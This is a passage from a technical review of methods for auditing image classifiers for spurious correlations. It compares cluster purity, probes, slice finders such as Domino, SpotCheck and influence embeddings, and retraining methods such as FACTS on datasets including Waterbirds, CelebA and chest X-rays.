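Purity means little without a baseline, because even a random cluster will have high purity if nearly everyone in the dataset belongs to the same group. *SAGE* (2026), which describes a method for generating extra training images of rare groups, gives the group counts needed to calculate one. A single cluster containing the whole CelebA training set would have a purity of 85% for hair colour and 58% for gender. The 97% purity for gender is therefore far above the baseline, so the activations clearly encode gender.

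However, the figure is almost unaffected by how blond men are clustered, because they make up only 0.9% of the training set. If all of them were clustered with blond women and everyone else were separated perfectly, purity for gender would still be 99.1%. Most of the measured separation must come from people without blond hair, of whom 52% are women and 48% are men. A classifier can therefore encode the correlate clearly while the group it fails on remains mixed with the majority.

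The same caution applies to *SAGE*'s measurements, which use embeddings from outside the classifier. *SAGE* splits each class into many small clusters, 1,089 for CelebA and 180 for Waterbirds with CLIP embeddings.

| Embedding | Waterbirds | CelebA (gender) |
|---|---|---|
| One cluster per class (baseline) | 86.0% | 58.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 93.1% | 87.4% |
| DINOv2 | 86.9% | 95.6% |
| CLIP | 93.7% | 98.2% |

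DINOv2, an image network trained without labels, scores 86.9% on Waterbirds, but not splitting the classes at all would score 86.0%. The general-purpose ResNet-50 scores 87.4% on CelebA, well below the 97.3% that Le and colleagues got with only eight clusters from a classifier trained to predict hair colour. The comparison is rough because the clustering methods differ, but it suggests that learning to predict hair colour made gender more prominent in the activations.

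Embeddings from an outside model can also depend heavily on a correlate. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) measured this on UrbanCars, a dataset of car images in which the background is one of two correlates. Pairs of images with the same class and background had an average cosine similarity of 0.630 (identical directions would give 1). The average was 0.589 for pairs with the same class but different backgrounds, and 0.584 for pairs with the same background but different classes. Clusters in such an embedding space are likely to follow the background whether or not the audited classifier relies on it.

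### Retraining as a test of the clusters

Seo, Lee and Han (2021), in *Unsupervised Learning of Debiased Representations with Pseudo-Attributes*, also clustered full activations, using k-means with eight clusters. They treated the clusters within each class as stand-ins for the unknown correlate and trained a new model in which each image in cluster k has the weight

$$\omega_k = \frac{\text{average loss in cluster } k}{\text{number of images in cluster } k}$$

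If two clusters have the same average loss and one is 20 times smaller, each image in the smaller cluster gets 20 times as much weight. On hair colour, worst-group accuracy rose from 41.0% to 82.5%, compared with 87.9% for a method that used gender labels. Averaged over 22 CelebA attributes correlated with gender, worst-group accuracy rose from 39.9% to 69.8%, the same as with gender labels. The results levelled off from about four clusters upwards, so they did not depend on choosing exactly the right number of clusters.

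The activations therefore contain enough information to repair much of the failure without gender labels. But accuracy after retraining is an indirect measure of how well clusters match groups, since it also depends on how retraining uses the clusters. When Seo and colleagues weighted clusters by loss alone, worst-group accuracy was 57.4%, compared with 76.6% when they used size alone. George also concentrates on loss, and its accuracy was similarly low at 53.7%. Its retraining rule may therefore explain some of its poor result on CelebA, although the same rule gave 87.3% with the much purer BiT clusters.

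Seo and colleagues offer a map of the activations as evidence of separation, with men and women occupying different regions. The map includes only people without blond hair, so it doesn't show where the blond men lie.

Li and colleagues tested more directly whether the groups matter. Following their theorem, they marked every image that lay closer to the other class's average than to its own class's average. They used the two resulting groups to estimate what each class would look like without the correlate, and adjusted the activations and the last layer accordingly. On Waterbirds, accuracy in the worst group rose from 72.6% to 91.1%. With random groups, it reached only 74.0%, so most of the gain depended on which images were marked.

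The method also worked on CheXpert, a collection of more than 200,000 chest X-rays for which the researchers specified no spurious correlate. Accuracy in the worst group rose from 31.2% to 70.2%, while a method that used group labels reached 74.5%. Heat maps suggested that the original model relied on medical devices and that the corrected model relied on clinically relevant areas.

This marking rule is closer to sorting by errors than it first appears. If μ₁ and μ₀ are the average activations of the two classes, an image with activations z lies closer to μ₀ when

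$$(\mu_1-\mu_0)\cdot z < \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert\mu_1\rVert^2-\lVert\mu_0\rVert^2\right)$$

The left side is a weighted sum of the activations, so the rule is a simple classifier, and the marked images are its mistakes. The rule can work even if the exceptions don't form a cluster.

The conditions were also favourable, because Li and colleagues learned the correction from the validation set, and in Waterbirds half of the validation images are exceptions, compared with 5% of the training images. An auditor whose data resemble the training data would have far fewer exceptions. Li and colleagues add that the method may not suit weaker correlates.

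### Clustering explanations and searching for directions

A model can encode an attribute without using it, so some researchers cluster explanations of the model's predictions instead of clustering its activations. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) computes a heat map of how much each part of an image contributed to the prediction, then groups similar heat maps. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) demonstrates the method on handwritten zeros, half of them coloured red. The heat maps formed two clusters, one for zeros that the model recognised by colour and one for those it recognised by shape.

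Colouring half of the zeros made both groups large. Delzer and Bender also tried SpRAy on small datasets with strong correlations and very few exceptions, where it struggled with severe imbalance and complex features. Heat maps bring the search closer to the features the model uses, but rare exceptions are still hard to separate.

*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* looks for directions in the activations instead of groups of images. It takes the images that a model assigns to one class, cuts them into patches and computes each patch's last-layer activations. It then finds ten directions, called concepts, whose weighted sums, with non-negative weights, approximately reproduce the activations of every patch. On Waterbirds, this reliably produced a concept dominated by the background. That concept was clear only with at least ten concepts and patches about 50 pixels wide, which are large enough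 to show some structure but small compared with the whole image.

Gender in CelebA was much harder to find than the background in Waterbirds. The method identifies the concepts most likely to be spurious by how they would have to change to correct the model's errors. On Waterbirds, the significant correlations between these concepts and the background averaged 0.39, compared with 0.15 for the other concepts. On CelebA, the averages for gender were 0.16 and 0.12, and no concept's correlation with gender exceeded 0.4.

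The study suggests that patches of a single size do not capture an attribute as high-level as gender, and that the small number of blond people may make this harder. Le and colleagues' clusters make it unlikely that gender was missing from the activations, although those clusters came from a different network. An auditor who read a list of ten concepts could therefore miss a correlate that the network encodes strongly.

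### Probing for an attribute with labels

A probe learns from labels for the attribute, so it can detect differences too small to form a cluster. *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification* (Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker, 2023) uses a probe to study how biased training changes what a network encodes. It uses five datasets of skin images, retinal images and chest X-rays. The attributes are age, sex, race and skin type, giving eleven combinations of dataset and attribute.

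They first trained networks to recognise each attribute, to see how much information about it the images contained. The AUC ranged from 0.642 for sex in retinal images to 0.986 for sex in one set of chest X-rays. For each combination, they then trained ten disease classifiers on the original labels and ten on biased labels. To create the bias, they relabelled 25% of the diseased patients in one group as healthy. This is label noise in a single group rather than a typical spurious correlation, but it also makes the attribute useful for predicting the training label.

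The effect depends on whether a network can recognise the group. For an image x, a label y and a group a, the training labels follow

$$P_{\text{train}}(y\mid x)=\sum_a P_{\text{train}}(y\mid x,a)\,P(a\mid x)$$

If the image reveals the group, P(a|x) is close to 0 or 1, and the network can learn a separate rule for each group. If not, it can only learn an average of the rules. Suppose the two groups are equally common and an uncertain case has a 60% probability of disease. In the mislabelled group, the training labels lower this to 45%, so a network that recognises the group classifies the patient as healthy. A network that can't tell the groups apart learns the average of 60% and 45%, or 52.5%, and still predicts disease.

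The trained classifiers behaved roughly this way. When the attribute's AUC was below 0.9, the biased labels did not significantly reduce accuracy for either group. As the AUC increased, accuracy fell further in the mislabelled group, while the other group was mostly unaffected.

For the probing test, Jones and colleagues froze each disease classifier and retrained only its last layer to predict the attribute. In models trained on biased labels, the probe did better on attributes that were easier to recognise from the images. In models trained on the original labels, probe performance was not significantly associated with ease of recognition. Both sets of models used the same images, so the labels must account for the difference. Networks appear to encode more about a group when doing so helps them fit the training labels.

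Jones and colleagues conclude that the models trained on unbiased data do not appear to exploit the attribute. Their probe can't establish this, because it measures how well a model encodes the attribute, not whether the model relies on it. Some of these models may also have encoded the attribute well, even though there was no significant trend across eleven combinations.

For the biased models, the pattern of errors is better evidence of reliance. If a network makes its extra mistakes mainly in one group, its predictions must depend on something that distinguishes the groups. The errors alone don't show whether that is the attribute itself or something correlated with it.

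An auditor could run this probe only if they already suspected age, sex, race or skin type and had labels for it. Even with labels, a probe can mislead if the attribute is correlated with the class. In the Waterbirds training set, the type of bird correctly predicts the background 95% of the time, so a probe with 95% accuracy may have detected only the bird. Delzer and Bender recommend estimating a correlate's direction from images of a single class, because otherwise the result mixes the correlate with the feature the task is about.

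A large probe can also memorise its training examples. *Assessing Intersectional Bias in Representations of Pre-Trained Image Recognition Models* (2025) trained probes to recognise 126 groups, each defined by a combination of attributes. A linear probe on the full activations of one of ResNet-50's earlier layers would need more than 101 million weights, far too many for the available data. The study found a large gap between training and validation accuracy and suggests overfitting as a possible cause. The same probe would need about 258,000 weights on ResNet-50's last hidden layer, which has only 2,048 activations. That is still enough to memorise a small dataset, so only accuracy on new images is good evidence that a network encodes an attribute.

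## Benchmarks that compare activations with outside embeddings

On CelebA, George produced better clusters from BiT embeddings than from the classifier's own activations, but it produced worse ones on the other datasets it was tested on. With so few datasets, the difference could come from the type of failure, the type of image or chance. Eyuboglu and colleagues built Domino's much larger benchmark to compare slice finders. It has 1,235 settings, each with a trained classifier, labelled data and a planted slice on which the classifier does badly. Of these, 706 are correlation settings.

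| | Rare | Correlation | Noisy-label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural images | 177 | 520 | 287 | 984 |
| Chest X-rays | 15 | 176 | 30 | 221 |
| EEG (brain recordings) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| All | 202 | 706 | 327 | 1,235 |

### Planting a correlation

To plant a correlation, Eyuboglu and colleagues start from a dataset that records both the label Y and some other attribute C. They then drop examples until the two have a chosen correlation α, between 0.2 and 0.8. (At 0 there is no link, and at 1 the two always coincide.) If the final dataset has n examples, and Y and C are present in shares μ_Y and μ_C of them, the number that must have both is approximately

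$$n_{11} = n\,\mu_Y\,\mu_C + \alpha\,n\,\sigma_Y\,\sigma_C, \qquad \sigma=\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$$

The first term is the number expected if there were no correlation, and the second is the excess that creates one. The other three cells follow by subtraction.

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 images and each attribute appears in half of them. With α = 0.8, 4,500 images have both attributes, 4,500 have neither, and 1,000 are exceptions with only one. With α = 0.2, there are 4,000 exceptions. Exceptions therefore make up 10% to 40% of such a dataset, compared with 5% of the Waterbirds training set. The slice finder searches data with the same correlation as the training data, so exceptions are equally common there.

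The benchmark then trains a ResNet-18 from scratch on the natural images or X-rays. It includes a setting only if the classifier's accuracy is at least 10 points lower inside the slice than outside it.

In *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues chose 30,000 CelebA photographs in which neckties and eyeglasses had a correlation of 0.8, and trained a network to detect neckties. Among people without a tie, the network was right 99.1% of the time overall but only 51.9% of the time for those wearing glasses. Domino returned a slice of 69 images, and the ten ranked highest all showed someone with glasses and no tie, a precision-at-10 of 1.

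Finders score lower in most cases, though some of the low scores may understate how well they work. A trained classifier can also fail on groups that nobody planted, and a finder gets no credit for returning one of those. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore also simulated classifiers whose errors outside the planted slice were random. Simulated classifiers have no activations, so only trained ones can be used to compare activations with outside embeddings.

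### Domino's mixture model

Domino treats the data as a mixture of slices. Each slice j has a size, a bell curve over the embeddings, a distribution over true labels and a distribution over the classifier's predictions. The algorithm looks for the slices that make the observed data most likely, by maximising

$$\sum_{i}\log\sum_{j}P(S_j)\,P(z_i\mid S_j)\,P(y_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma}\,P(\hat{y}_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma}$$

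Here z is whichever embedding the user supplies. The algorithm alternates between computing the probability that each example belongs to each slice and re-estimating every slice from its probable members.

The exponent γ controls how much the label and prediction count compared with the embedding. Eyuboglu and colleagues set it to 10. If an example's label has a probability of 0.9 under one slice and 0.1 under another, the label alone favours the first slice by 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion to one. The weight is so large because an embedding has many numbers, which together can outweigh the label. This is probably why a simpler approach, which adds the classifier's loss to the embedding as one more number, often failed to find the slices.

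Domino also uses the classifier's errors to initialize its slices. Each slice begins with examples drawn almost entirely from one cell of the confusion matrix, which counts examples by true label and prediction. With two classes, the cells are true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. When Eyuboglu and colleagues started from k-means clusters of the embeddings instead, the slices mixed errors with correct predictions. Domino fits 25 slices and returns those in which the predictions differ most from the labels.

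### Changing only the embedding

Comparisons of slice finders usually change the algorithm and the embedding together, but Eyuboglu and colleagues kept the mixture model fixed and changed only the embedding. On natural images with trained classifiers, CLIP and BiT embeddings did equally well, and both beat the classifier's own activations by nearly 15 points in mean precision-at-10.

The gap between CLIP and the activations was much smaller on correlation slices. Since these slices make up over half of the natural-image settings and the overall gap is 15 points, the gap on the remaining settings must average well above 15. For example, if the gap were 5 points on correlation slices, it would have to average about 26 on the others.

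Chest X-rays showed a similar pattern. The outside embeddings included two from networks trained on X-rays paired with radiologists' reports. The classifier's activations gave the worst results on rare and noisy-label slices but were competitive with the report-trained embeddings on correlation slices.

In these results, activations do best relative to outside embeddings on spurious correlations. This contradicts the claim that slice finders based on activations are weakest on such failures, and it fits Eyuboglu and colleagues' argument that a classifier's reliance on a correlate should leave a trace in its activations. Rare slices were also generally harder to find than correlation slices with every embedding, including the activations.

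The chest X-rays also help to rule out a difference between datasets as the explanation for the pattern, because those settings all come from one collection, MIMIC-CXR. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025) note in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* that in the public version of the benchmark, the correlation slices come from CelebA and the other two types from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs of objects. CLIP and BiT might be better at separating kinds of object than features of faces. The X-ray evidence is thinner, though, with only 15 rare and 30 noisy-label settings.

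Domino can also use CLIP's text network to describe a slice, an advantage that precision-at-10 does not measure. A classifier's activations have no matching text network. Domino averages the embeddings in the slice, subtracts the average for the slice's most common class and looks for the phrase whose embedding best matches the difference. On natural images, it ranked the correct name first among thousands of phrases for 41.0% of correlation slices. But the descriptions can mislead, and Konforti and colleagues report that for one group of misclassified women in CelebA, Domino attributed the errors to "man".

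### How much the errors reveal on their own

Eyuboglu and colleagues included a simple baseline that returns the cells of the confusion matrix as its slices. It uses no embedding, so it can't separate one false positive from another. It still beat the mixture model with CLIP embeddings on correlation slices in natural images, and it also did well on correlation slices in X-rays and EEG recordings. Eyuboglu and colleagues suggest that inspecting the confusion matrix may be enough when a correlation is strong. On rare and noisy-label slices in natural images, however, the mixture model had a mean precision-at-10 of 0.639, about twice that of George, the next-best method.

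The baseline does well because many of the errors are exceptions. Their share of the errors depends on how common they are in the data. The table shows this share for a classifier that, as in the 2,000-patient example, is 95% accurate on examples that follow the link and 40% accurate on exceptions.

| Exceptions as a share of the data | Exceptions as a share of the errors |
|---|---|
| 5% (the 2,000 patients) | 39% |
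| 10% (α = 0.8, even split) | 57% |
| 40% (α = 0.2, even split) | 89% |

The last figure is probably too high for a real classifier, since a weak correlation would usually cause a smaller gap in accuracy. But in datasets built this way, exceptions would often make up most of a random sample of ten errors. If exceptions were rarer, an auditor could not expect the same result.

The small gap between CLIP and activations on correlation slices has two possible explanations. The activations may contain a separate trace of the correlate, as Eyuboglu and colleagues suggest. Or the choice of embedding may matter less there because the mixture model already has the labels and predictions, which do much to identify the slice. In that case, activations that encoded nothing beyond the prediction could score well, even though the auditor would learn nothing by looking inside the model. Replacing the activations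 with the model's output score could distinguish the two explanations. If precision stayed the same, any other information in the activations would have added nothing.

*A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* gives some idea of how much an embedding helps find each type of failure, compared with using the errors alone. It runs Domino's mixture model on embeddings from BioMedCLIP, a biomedical relative of CLIP, and reports mean precision-at-10 over repeated runs. The baseline is the share of all misclassified test images that have the planted attribute. The planted correlation, between support devices and healthy lungs, has a strength of 0.7.

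| Input | Correlation | Rare | Noisy-label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors only (baseline) | 0.472 | 0.301 | 0.672 |
| Image | 0.567 | 0.621 | 0.667 |
| Image and report | 0.565 | 0.696 | 0.649 |
| Image and metadata | 0.638 | 0.761 | 0.687 |
| Metadata only | 0.538 | 0.909 | 0.364 |

Image embeddings outperformed the errors by about 10 points on the correlation and 32 points on the rare slice. Metadata alone worked so well on the rare slice because it includes whether an X-ray was taken from the side, which was the planted attribute. On noisy labels, image embeddings did no better than the errors.

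The study can't show whether activations would have done better, because it never uses the classifier's activations. Its test data also made high scores easier to get. Each test set had only 300 images, and the planted group made up 20% of them. When the study raised this share to 30% for noisy labels, every embedding's score improved.

### SpotCheck and failures planted with wrong labels

Plumb and colleagues obtained a very different ranking with SpotCheck, a benchmark of computer-generated images. The images show squares, circles, rectangles and text in various colours, sizes and textures, and a ResNet-18 classifies each image by whether it contains a square. Each network fails on one to three planted groups, such as images with an orange square, a striped circle and a grey background. This example combines five features, because the presence of each shape counts as a feature, and the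 planted groups in the main experiments combine five to seven. Because the researchers control every feature, they can check that the network has no other failing groups.

SpotCheck also has a stricter measure than precision-at-10, the discovery rate, which is the share of planted groups that a finder discovers. A slice counts towards a planted group only if at least 80% of its images belong to that group. The finder discovers the group only if the slices that count towards it together contain at least 80% of the group's images. A finder that returns ten correct images from a group but misses the others can therefore fail to discover it.

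Plumb and colleagues compared four methods:

- PlaneSpot, their own method, compresses the classifier's activations to two numbers per image, adds the classifier's confidence as a third and clusters the result with a mixture of bell curves.
- Spotlight searches the activations for a region of high loss, using the soft-edged ball described earlier.
- Domino uses CLIP embeddings and its mixture model.
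- Barlow grows a decision tree on features from a separate network, which its designers trained to resist small adversarial changes to the image.

They also ran all four on photographs from COCO and OpenImages, two collections with labelled objects. The groups there were simpler, such as zebras or elephants with people. Because the task was harder, they lowered the thresholds to 50% for COCO and to 50% and 30% for OpenImages.

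| Discovery rate | Synthetic images | COCO | OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot (activations) | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Spotlight (activations) | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.56 |
| Domino (CLIP) | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| Barlow (separate network) | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.39 |

A method based on activations came first on every dataset, although its lead on OpenImages was within the margin of error. But Spotlight also uses activations, and it found far fewer groups than Domino on COCO. The methods differ in algorithm as well as embedding, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of either.

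In another experiment, Plumb and colleagues isolated the effect of the embedding by running Domino's mixture model on the classifier's activations instead of CLIP embeddings. Its discovery rate on the synthetic images rose from 0.64 to 0.80, and the share of returned slices that matched no planted group fell from 7% to 2%. This is the opposite of the overall result in Domino's own benchmark, where CLIP embeddings beat activations with the same algorithm.

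Plumb and colleagues suggest that CLIP suits photographs better than drawings of coloured shapes because it learned from web images. They did not repeat the experiment on COCO, so the size of this effect is unknown.

How the failures were planted may matter just as much. In one benchmark, every training image in a planted group has the wrong label. To fit those labels, the network has to distinguish the group from other images, so training strongly pushes it to encode what defines the group. A spurious correlation similarly pushes the network to encode the correlate. But in the noisy-label settings of Domino's benchmark, no more than 30% of the labels in a group are wrong. The correct label is still the most likely one for every image, so training pushes the network much less to distinguish the group. This could explain why activations did badly on noisy labels in Domino's benchmark and well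 in the other.

Plumb and colleagues tried less extreme ways of planting failures in 50 of their configurations. When they flipped labels in the planted groups with a probability of 50%, the network learned all the intended failures in 36 configurations. At 30%, it did so in only five, and when they left the groups out of training, it did so in none. SpotCheck's results therefore describe an extreme kind of noisy-label slice, and they acknowledge that failures planted this way may differ from natural ones.

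### Groups that are visible but not found

A low score can mean either that the activations don't separate a group or that the algorithm fails to find it. Plumb and colleagues found that when PlaneSpot missed a group, it had often merged that group with another failing group. They inspected the two-dimensional maps of activations for ten of the clearest cases. In eight, the groups were easy to tell apart by eye, so the clustering step had merged groups that the activations kept separate.

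Plumb and colleagues found something similar with the blond men in CelebA, whom George had not separated well from blond women. On a two-dimensional map of a hair-colour classifier's activations, coloured by the classifier's confidence, the blond men showed up clearly as a low-confidence region. The map used far more information than George, which had made its cluster from a single number per image. Plumb and colleagues also knew which group they were looking for, which made it easier to spot. They note that many failing groups appear on such maps as small clusters, odd shapes or scattered outliers, which standard clustering algorithms are unlikely to return.

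PlaneSpot's discovery rate depends heavily on how much weight it gives the classifier's confidence. On the 20 configurations that Plumb and colleagues used for tuning, the rate was 0.57 with no weight on confidence and 0.95 with a small weight. An auditor would not have known which weight to choose, because tuning it this way requires data in which the failing groups are already labelled.

### Influence embeddings

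Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023), in *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, group test images by which training images affected their predictions. The idea is that two errors belong together if they have the same cause in the training data. An influence function estimates how the loss on a test image z would change if one removed a training image z′ and retrained the model:

$$I(z',z)=\nabla L(z')^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

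The gradient ∇L lists how a small change in each of the model's weights would change the loss on an image. H, the matrix of second derivatives, describes how these gradients change with the weights. Computing the influence of every training image would give a very long list for each test image. Wang and colleagues compress the calculation so that each image has a vector of about 100 numbers, and the dot product of two vectors approximates the influence. They then cluster the test images' vectors with k-means.

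These vectors come from the audited classifier and its training data, without an outside model. Their connection to activations is clearest when one considers only the last layer and leaves out H. The similarity between images i and j is then

$$\big[(y_i-p_i)\cdot(y_j-p_j)\big]\,\big(z_i\cdot z_j\big)$$

where z is now the image's activations, y is its label written as a 1 for the true class and a 0 for the others, and p is the list of predicted probabilities. The second factor is large when the activations are similar. The first is large when the classifier makes the same kind of mistake on both images. If it gives two collapsed lungs a 10% probability of being collapsed, the first factor is 1.62. If it gives one of them 10% and the other, correctly, 95%, the factor is only 0.09. Errors therefore dominate the clustering without a setting like Domino's γ.

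Wang and colleagues tested the method on the 1,235 settings of Domino's benchmark. Each cell lists the precision-at-10 of influence embeddings, followed by Domino's.

| | Rare | Correlation | Noisy-label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural images | 0.65 / 0.40 | 0.55 / 0.45 | 0.67 / 0.60 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.57 / 0.39 | 0.62 / 0.60 | 0.73 / 0.58 |
| EEG | 0.64 / 0.60 | 0.65 / 0.55 | 0.81 / 0.90 |

Influence embeddings outperformed Domino in eight of the nine comparisons. On images, their lead was largest on rare slices, where activations had done badly in the original experiment. A classifier that fails on a rare group can therefore still contain enough information to identify that group. Unlike Domino, the method uses gradients (sometimes from more than one layer), draws on the training data, and clusters with k-means. The comparison can't show which of these differences explain the better results.

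The method can also help an auditor trace the cause. In a bone-age estimation task, Wang and colleagues added a tag, a stripe or a blur to every training X-ray from one age group and left the test images unchanged. In each case, the worst slice consisted of test images from that age group. About 80% of the training images that most increased the loss on this slice carried the added mark. An auditor would still have to look at those images and notice the mark.

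That test was easier than searching for drain-free patients, because none of the test images had the mark. Every image in the age group was an exception, so a table of accuracy by class would have revealed the failure. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method can find an error only if the audit data contain examples of it.

### Rankings that depend on the test

Yu and colleagues reran several slice finders on 886 public settings from Domino's benchmark, all natural-image. Their own method, MCSD, links each image to its nearest neighbours in an outside embedding, then picks a set of images with high loss and many links to one another. The paper reports precision-at-10.

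| | Correlation | Rare | Noisy-label |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCSD | 0.474 | 0.611 | 0.606 |
| Domino | 0.362 | 0.525 | 0.517 |
| Spotlight | 0.323 | 0.287 | 0.432 |
| PlaneSpot | 0.261 | 0.181 | 0.294 |

PlaneSpot came first on SpotCheck but last here on every type of failure. Plumb and colleagues tuned it on failures like those in their test, and its sensitivity to its settings may explain part of the drop. Spotlight and PlaneSpot, both designed to use activations, did better on correlation slices than on rare ones, while Domino and MCSD did better on rare ones. This pattern fits the original finding about activations, but the algorithms differ too much for it to confirm that finding independently.

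Even Domino's scores depend on who ran it. Wang and colleagues reported scores of 0.45 on correlation slices and 0.40 on rare slices in natural images, so rare slices were harder. In the rerun by Yu and colleagues, correlation slices were harder by 16 points. The choice of settings may explain part of the difference. Small differences between methods in different papers are therefore weak evidence that one method is better, particularly since each paper's own method tends to score highest.

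Konforti and colleagues used datasets with a few well-known correlations instead of hundreds of planted ones. They tested on Waterbirds and on MetaShift, a set of photographs in which cats are mostly indoors and dogs mostly outdoors. For Waterbirds, they drew the audit data from the training set, so few images broke the correlation. The precision-at-10 scores with an ordinary network were as follows.

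| | Waterbirds | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|
| Domino (CLIP) | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| George (activations) | 0.34 | 0.64 |
| Spotlight (activations) | 0.05 | 0.07 |

George and Spotlight both search the classifier's activations, but their scores differ by 29 points on one dataset and 57 on the other. Both differences are larger than the gap of nearly 15 points between activations and outside embeddings in the controlled experiment. Konforti and colleagues suggest that high loss alone does not distinguish one kind of failure from another. Their method, CB-SLICE, scored about 0.8 on Waterbirds, but it needs a network trained to predict labelled concepts, which included the background.

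They also looked beyond the top ten images and measured what share of each whole matching slice belonged to the true group. For Domino on Waterbirds, the share fell from 53% in the top ten to 5% in the whole slice. For George, it fell from 34% to 15%. George ranked the first few images less accurately than Domino, but its slice as a whole contained a smaller share of images from outside the group. An auditor who used either slice to estimate the classifier's accuracy on the failing group would mostly be measuring its accuracy on other images.

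## Retraining experiments: memorised exceptions and amplified correlations

Slice finders mostly look for examples that a model gets wrong. But a large network may make almost no errors on its training data, because it can memorise each exception to a spurious correlation while still relying on the correlation for everything else. The failure then no longer shows up in its training errors, and may not show up in its training activations either. Some researchers therefore train a second network that is too restricted to memorise the exceptions, and search that one instead.

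### How a network fits exceptions without learning the task

Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, show the mechanism with a linear classifier. Each input has a genuine feature x_y, a correlate x_c and a long list ε of random numbers that differ for every example, like the exact pattern of shadows in one patient's X-ray. The classifier's score is

$$\text{score} = w_y\,x_y + w_c\,\gamma x_c + w_\epsilon\cdot\epsilon$$

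The factor γ makes the correlate larger and therefore quicker to learn. In the demonstration, γ is 5 and the correlate matches the label in 90% of the training examples.

The classifier learns the correlate first, so it misclassifies the exceptions. Without the random numbers, it can correct these errors only by giving more weight to the genuine feature, which also makes it classify new exceptions correctly. With the random numbers, it can instead adjust w_ε until each exception's own noise outweighs the misleading correlate. This brings the training loss to zero without requiring the classifier to learn the genuine feature. A new exception has different noise, which w_ε does not fit, so the correlate determines the prediction.

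Bayat and colleagues prove an extreme version of this. With enough data, enough random numbers and a large enough γ, the classifier's accuracy on its training data approaches 100%, while its predictions on new data follow the correlate. This is the worst case for an auditor, because a chest X-ray model of this kind would be right about every training patient, with or without a drain. There would be no accuracy gap, so the guarantee that a gap implies different activations would not apply.

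Trained networks show the same tendency to a lesser degree. On Waterbirds, Bayat and colleagues estimated how much the probability a network assigns to an example's correct label would fall if that example were left out of the training set. The fall was larger for exceptions, so the network's predictions for them depended more on training on those particular images.

*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) looked for the neurons responsible for memorising exceptions. The researchers zeroed up to three neurons in a network trained on Waterbirds, choosing those with the largest weights or the most influence on a group's loss. Training accuracy on exceptions changed by up to 12.0 percentage points (equivalent to 22 of the 184 landbirds on water), compared with at most 2.2 points on typical examples. Accuracy on new exceptions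 stayed fairly stable, which suggests that these neurons help to store particular training images.

That network had memorised only some of its exceptions. It correctly classified 47.8% of the landbirds on water in the training set and 35.7% of those in the test set, so its training errors still revealed the failure. How much memorisation hides such a failure depends on the network and how long it trains.

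### Blurring the training images

A network that has fitted its exceptions may still classify them less robustly than other training examples. In *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, Kumar (2026) blurred every Waterbirds training image and recorded whether a fully trained network's prediction changed.

| Training group | Images | Prediction changed |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 7.3% |
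| Landbirds on water | 184 | 70.7% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 69.6% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 3.5% |

The test flagged 462 images, 169 of them exceptions. We calculate from the table that about half of the flagged waterbirds were on land, compared with 5% of all waterbirds. Giving the flagged images more weight in a second round of training raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when using the true group labels.

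Kumar attributes the changed predictions to the network memorising fine details of each exception, which blurring destroys. But the blur preserves coarse structure and colour, so it may also remove more of the bird than of the background. A network that recognised a waterbird on land could then predict from the land instead. The original network classified 57.3% of new waterbirds on land correctly, so it can't have been relying on memory alone. Under either explanation, the changed predictions help an auditor find the exceptions, and they come from the audited network itself. The evidence so far comes from one dataset, one training run and one strength of blur.

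### FACTS: restricting the network until it follows the correlate

Yenamandra, Ramesh and colleagues (2023), in *FACTS*, train a separate network to rely on the correlate as heavily as possible. (The name stands for "First Amplify Correlations and Then Slice".) They add a penalty on the size of the network's weights W to the usual loss:

$$\min_W\;\mathbb{E}\big[\text{loss}(h_W(x),y)\big]+\lambda\lVert W\rVert_2$$

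This penalty, known as weight decay, is part of most training recipes, with λ around 0.0001. Yenamandra and colleagues try values from 0.001 to 2. A heavy penalty keeps the weights small, so the network keeps the simple rule that fits most examples instead of memorising each exception.

They choose λ without group labels. For each value, they take the network at its highest training accuracy and measure the variance of the correct label's probability within each class. If every image in a class gets 0.99, the variance is zero. If 95% of the images get 0.9 and the other 5% get 0.1, the variance is 0.03. They keep the value of λ with the highest average variance, on the assumption that the images with low probabilities are exceptions.

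The main test uses NICO++, a collection of photographs of things in different settings. The network sorts them into six classes, each linked to its own setting, such as birds to grass and mammals to rock. In the hardest version, 95% of the images with a given setting belong to the linked class.

With standard training, the network's accuracy on typical training examples and on exceptions differed by only 0.001. After amplification, the gap was 0.23. An auditor who compared the two groups' training accuracy would therefore have found no problem in the standard network, even with labels for the settings.

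Yenamandra and colleagues also ranked the training images in each class from the lowest to the highest probability of the correct label. They scored the ranking by average precision, which takes the share of exceptions among the images from the top of the list down to each exception, then averages those shares. The score rose from 0.14 with standard training to 0.31 with amplification. A random order would score roughly 0.05, because about 5% of the images are exceptions. The standard network's confidence therefore still weakly distinguished the exceptions from other images, although its accuracy did not.

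Some ways of amplifying the correlation did not help. A loss function designed to favour easy examples scored 0.13, no better than standard training. Retraining only the last layer scored 0.25. When training stopped also mattered, and one published rule for deciding this gave 0.06. Using group labels to choose the best network would have given 0.36, so the automatic choice came fairly close.

### Several kinds of exception in one class

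NICO++ requires sorting exceptions into slices as well as finding them. Birds, for example, can appear on rock, in water, in autumn scenes, in dim light or in a general outdoor setting, and each combination of class and setting is a separate slice. The six classes give 30 slices, compared with two in Waterbirds and one in CelebA.

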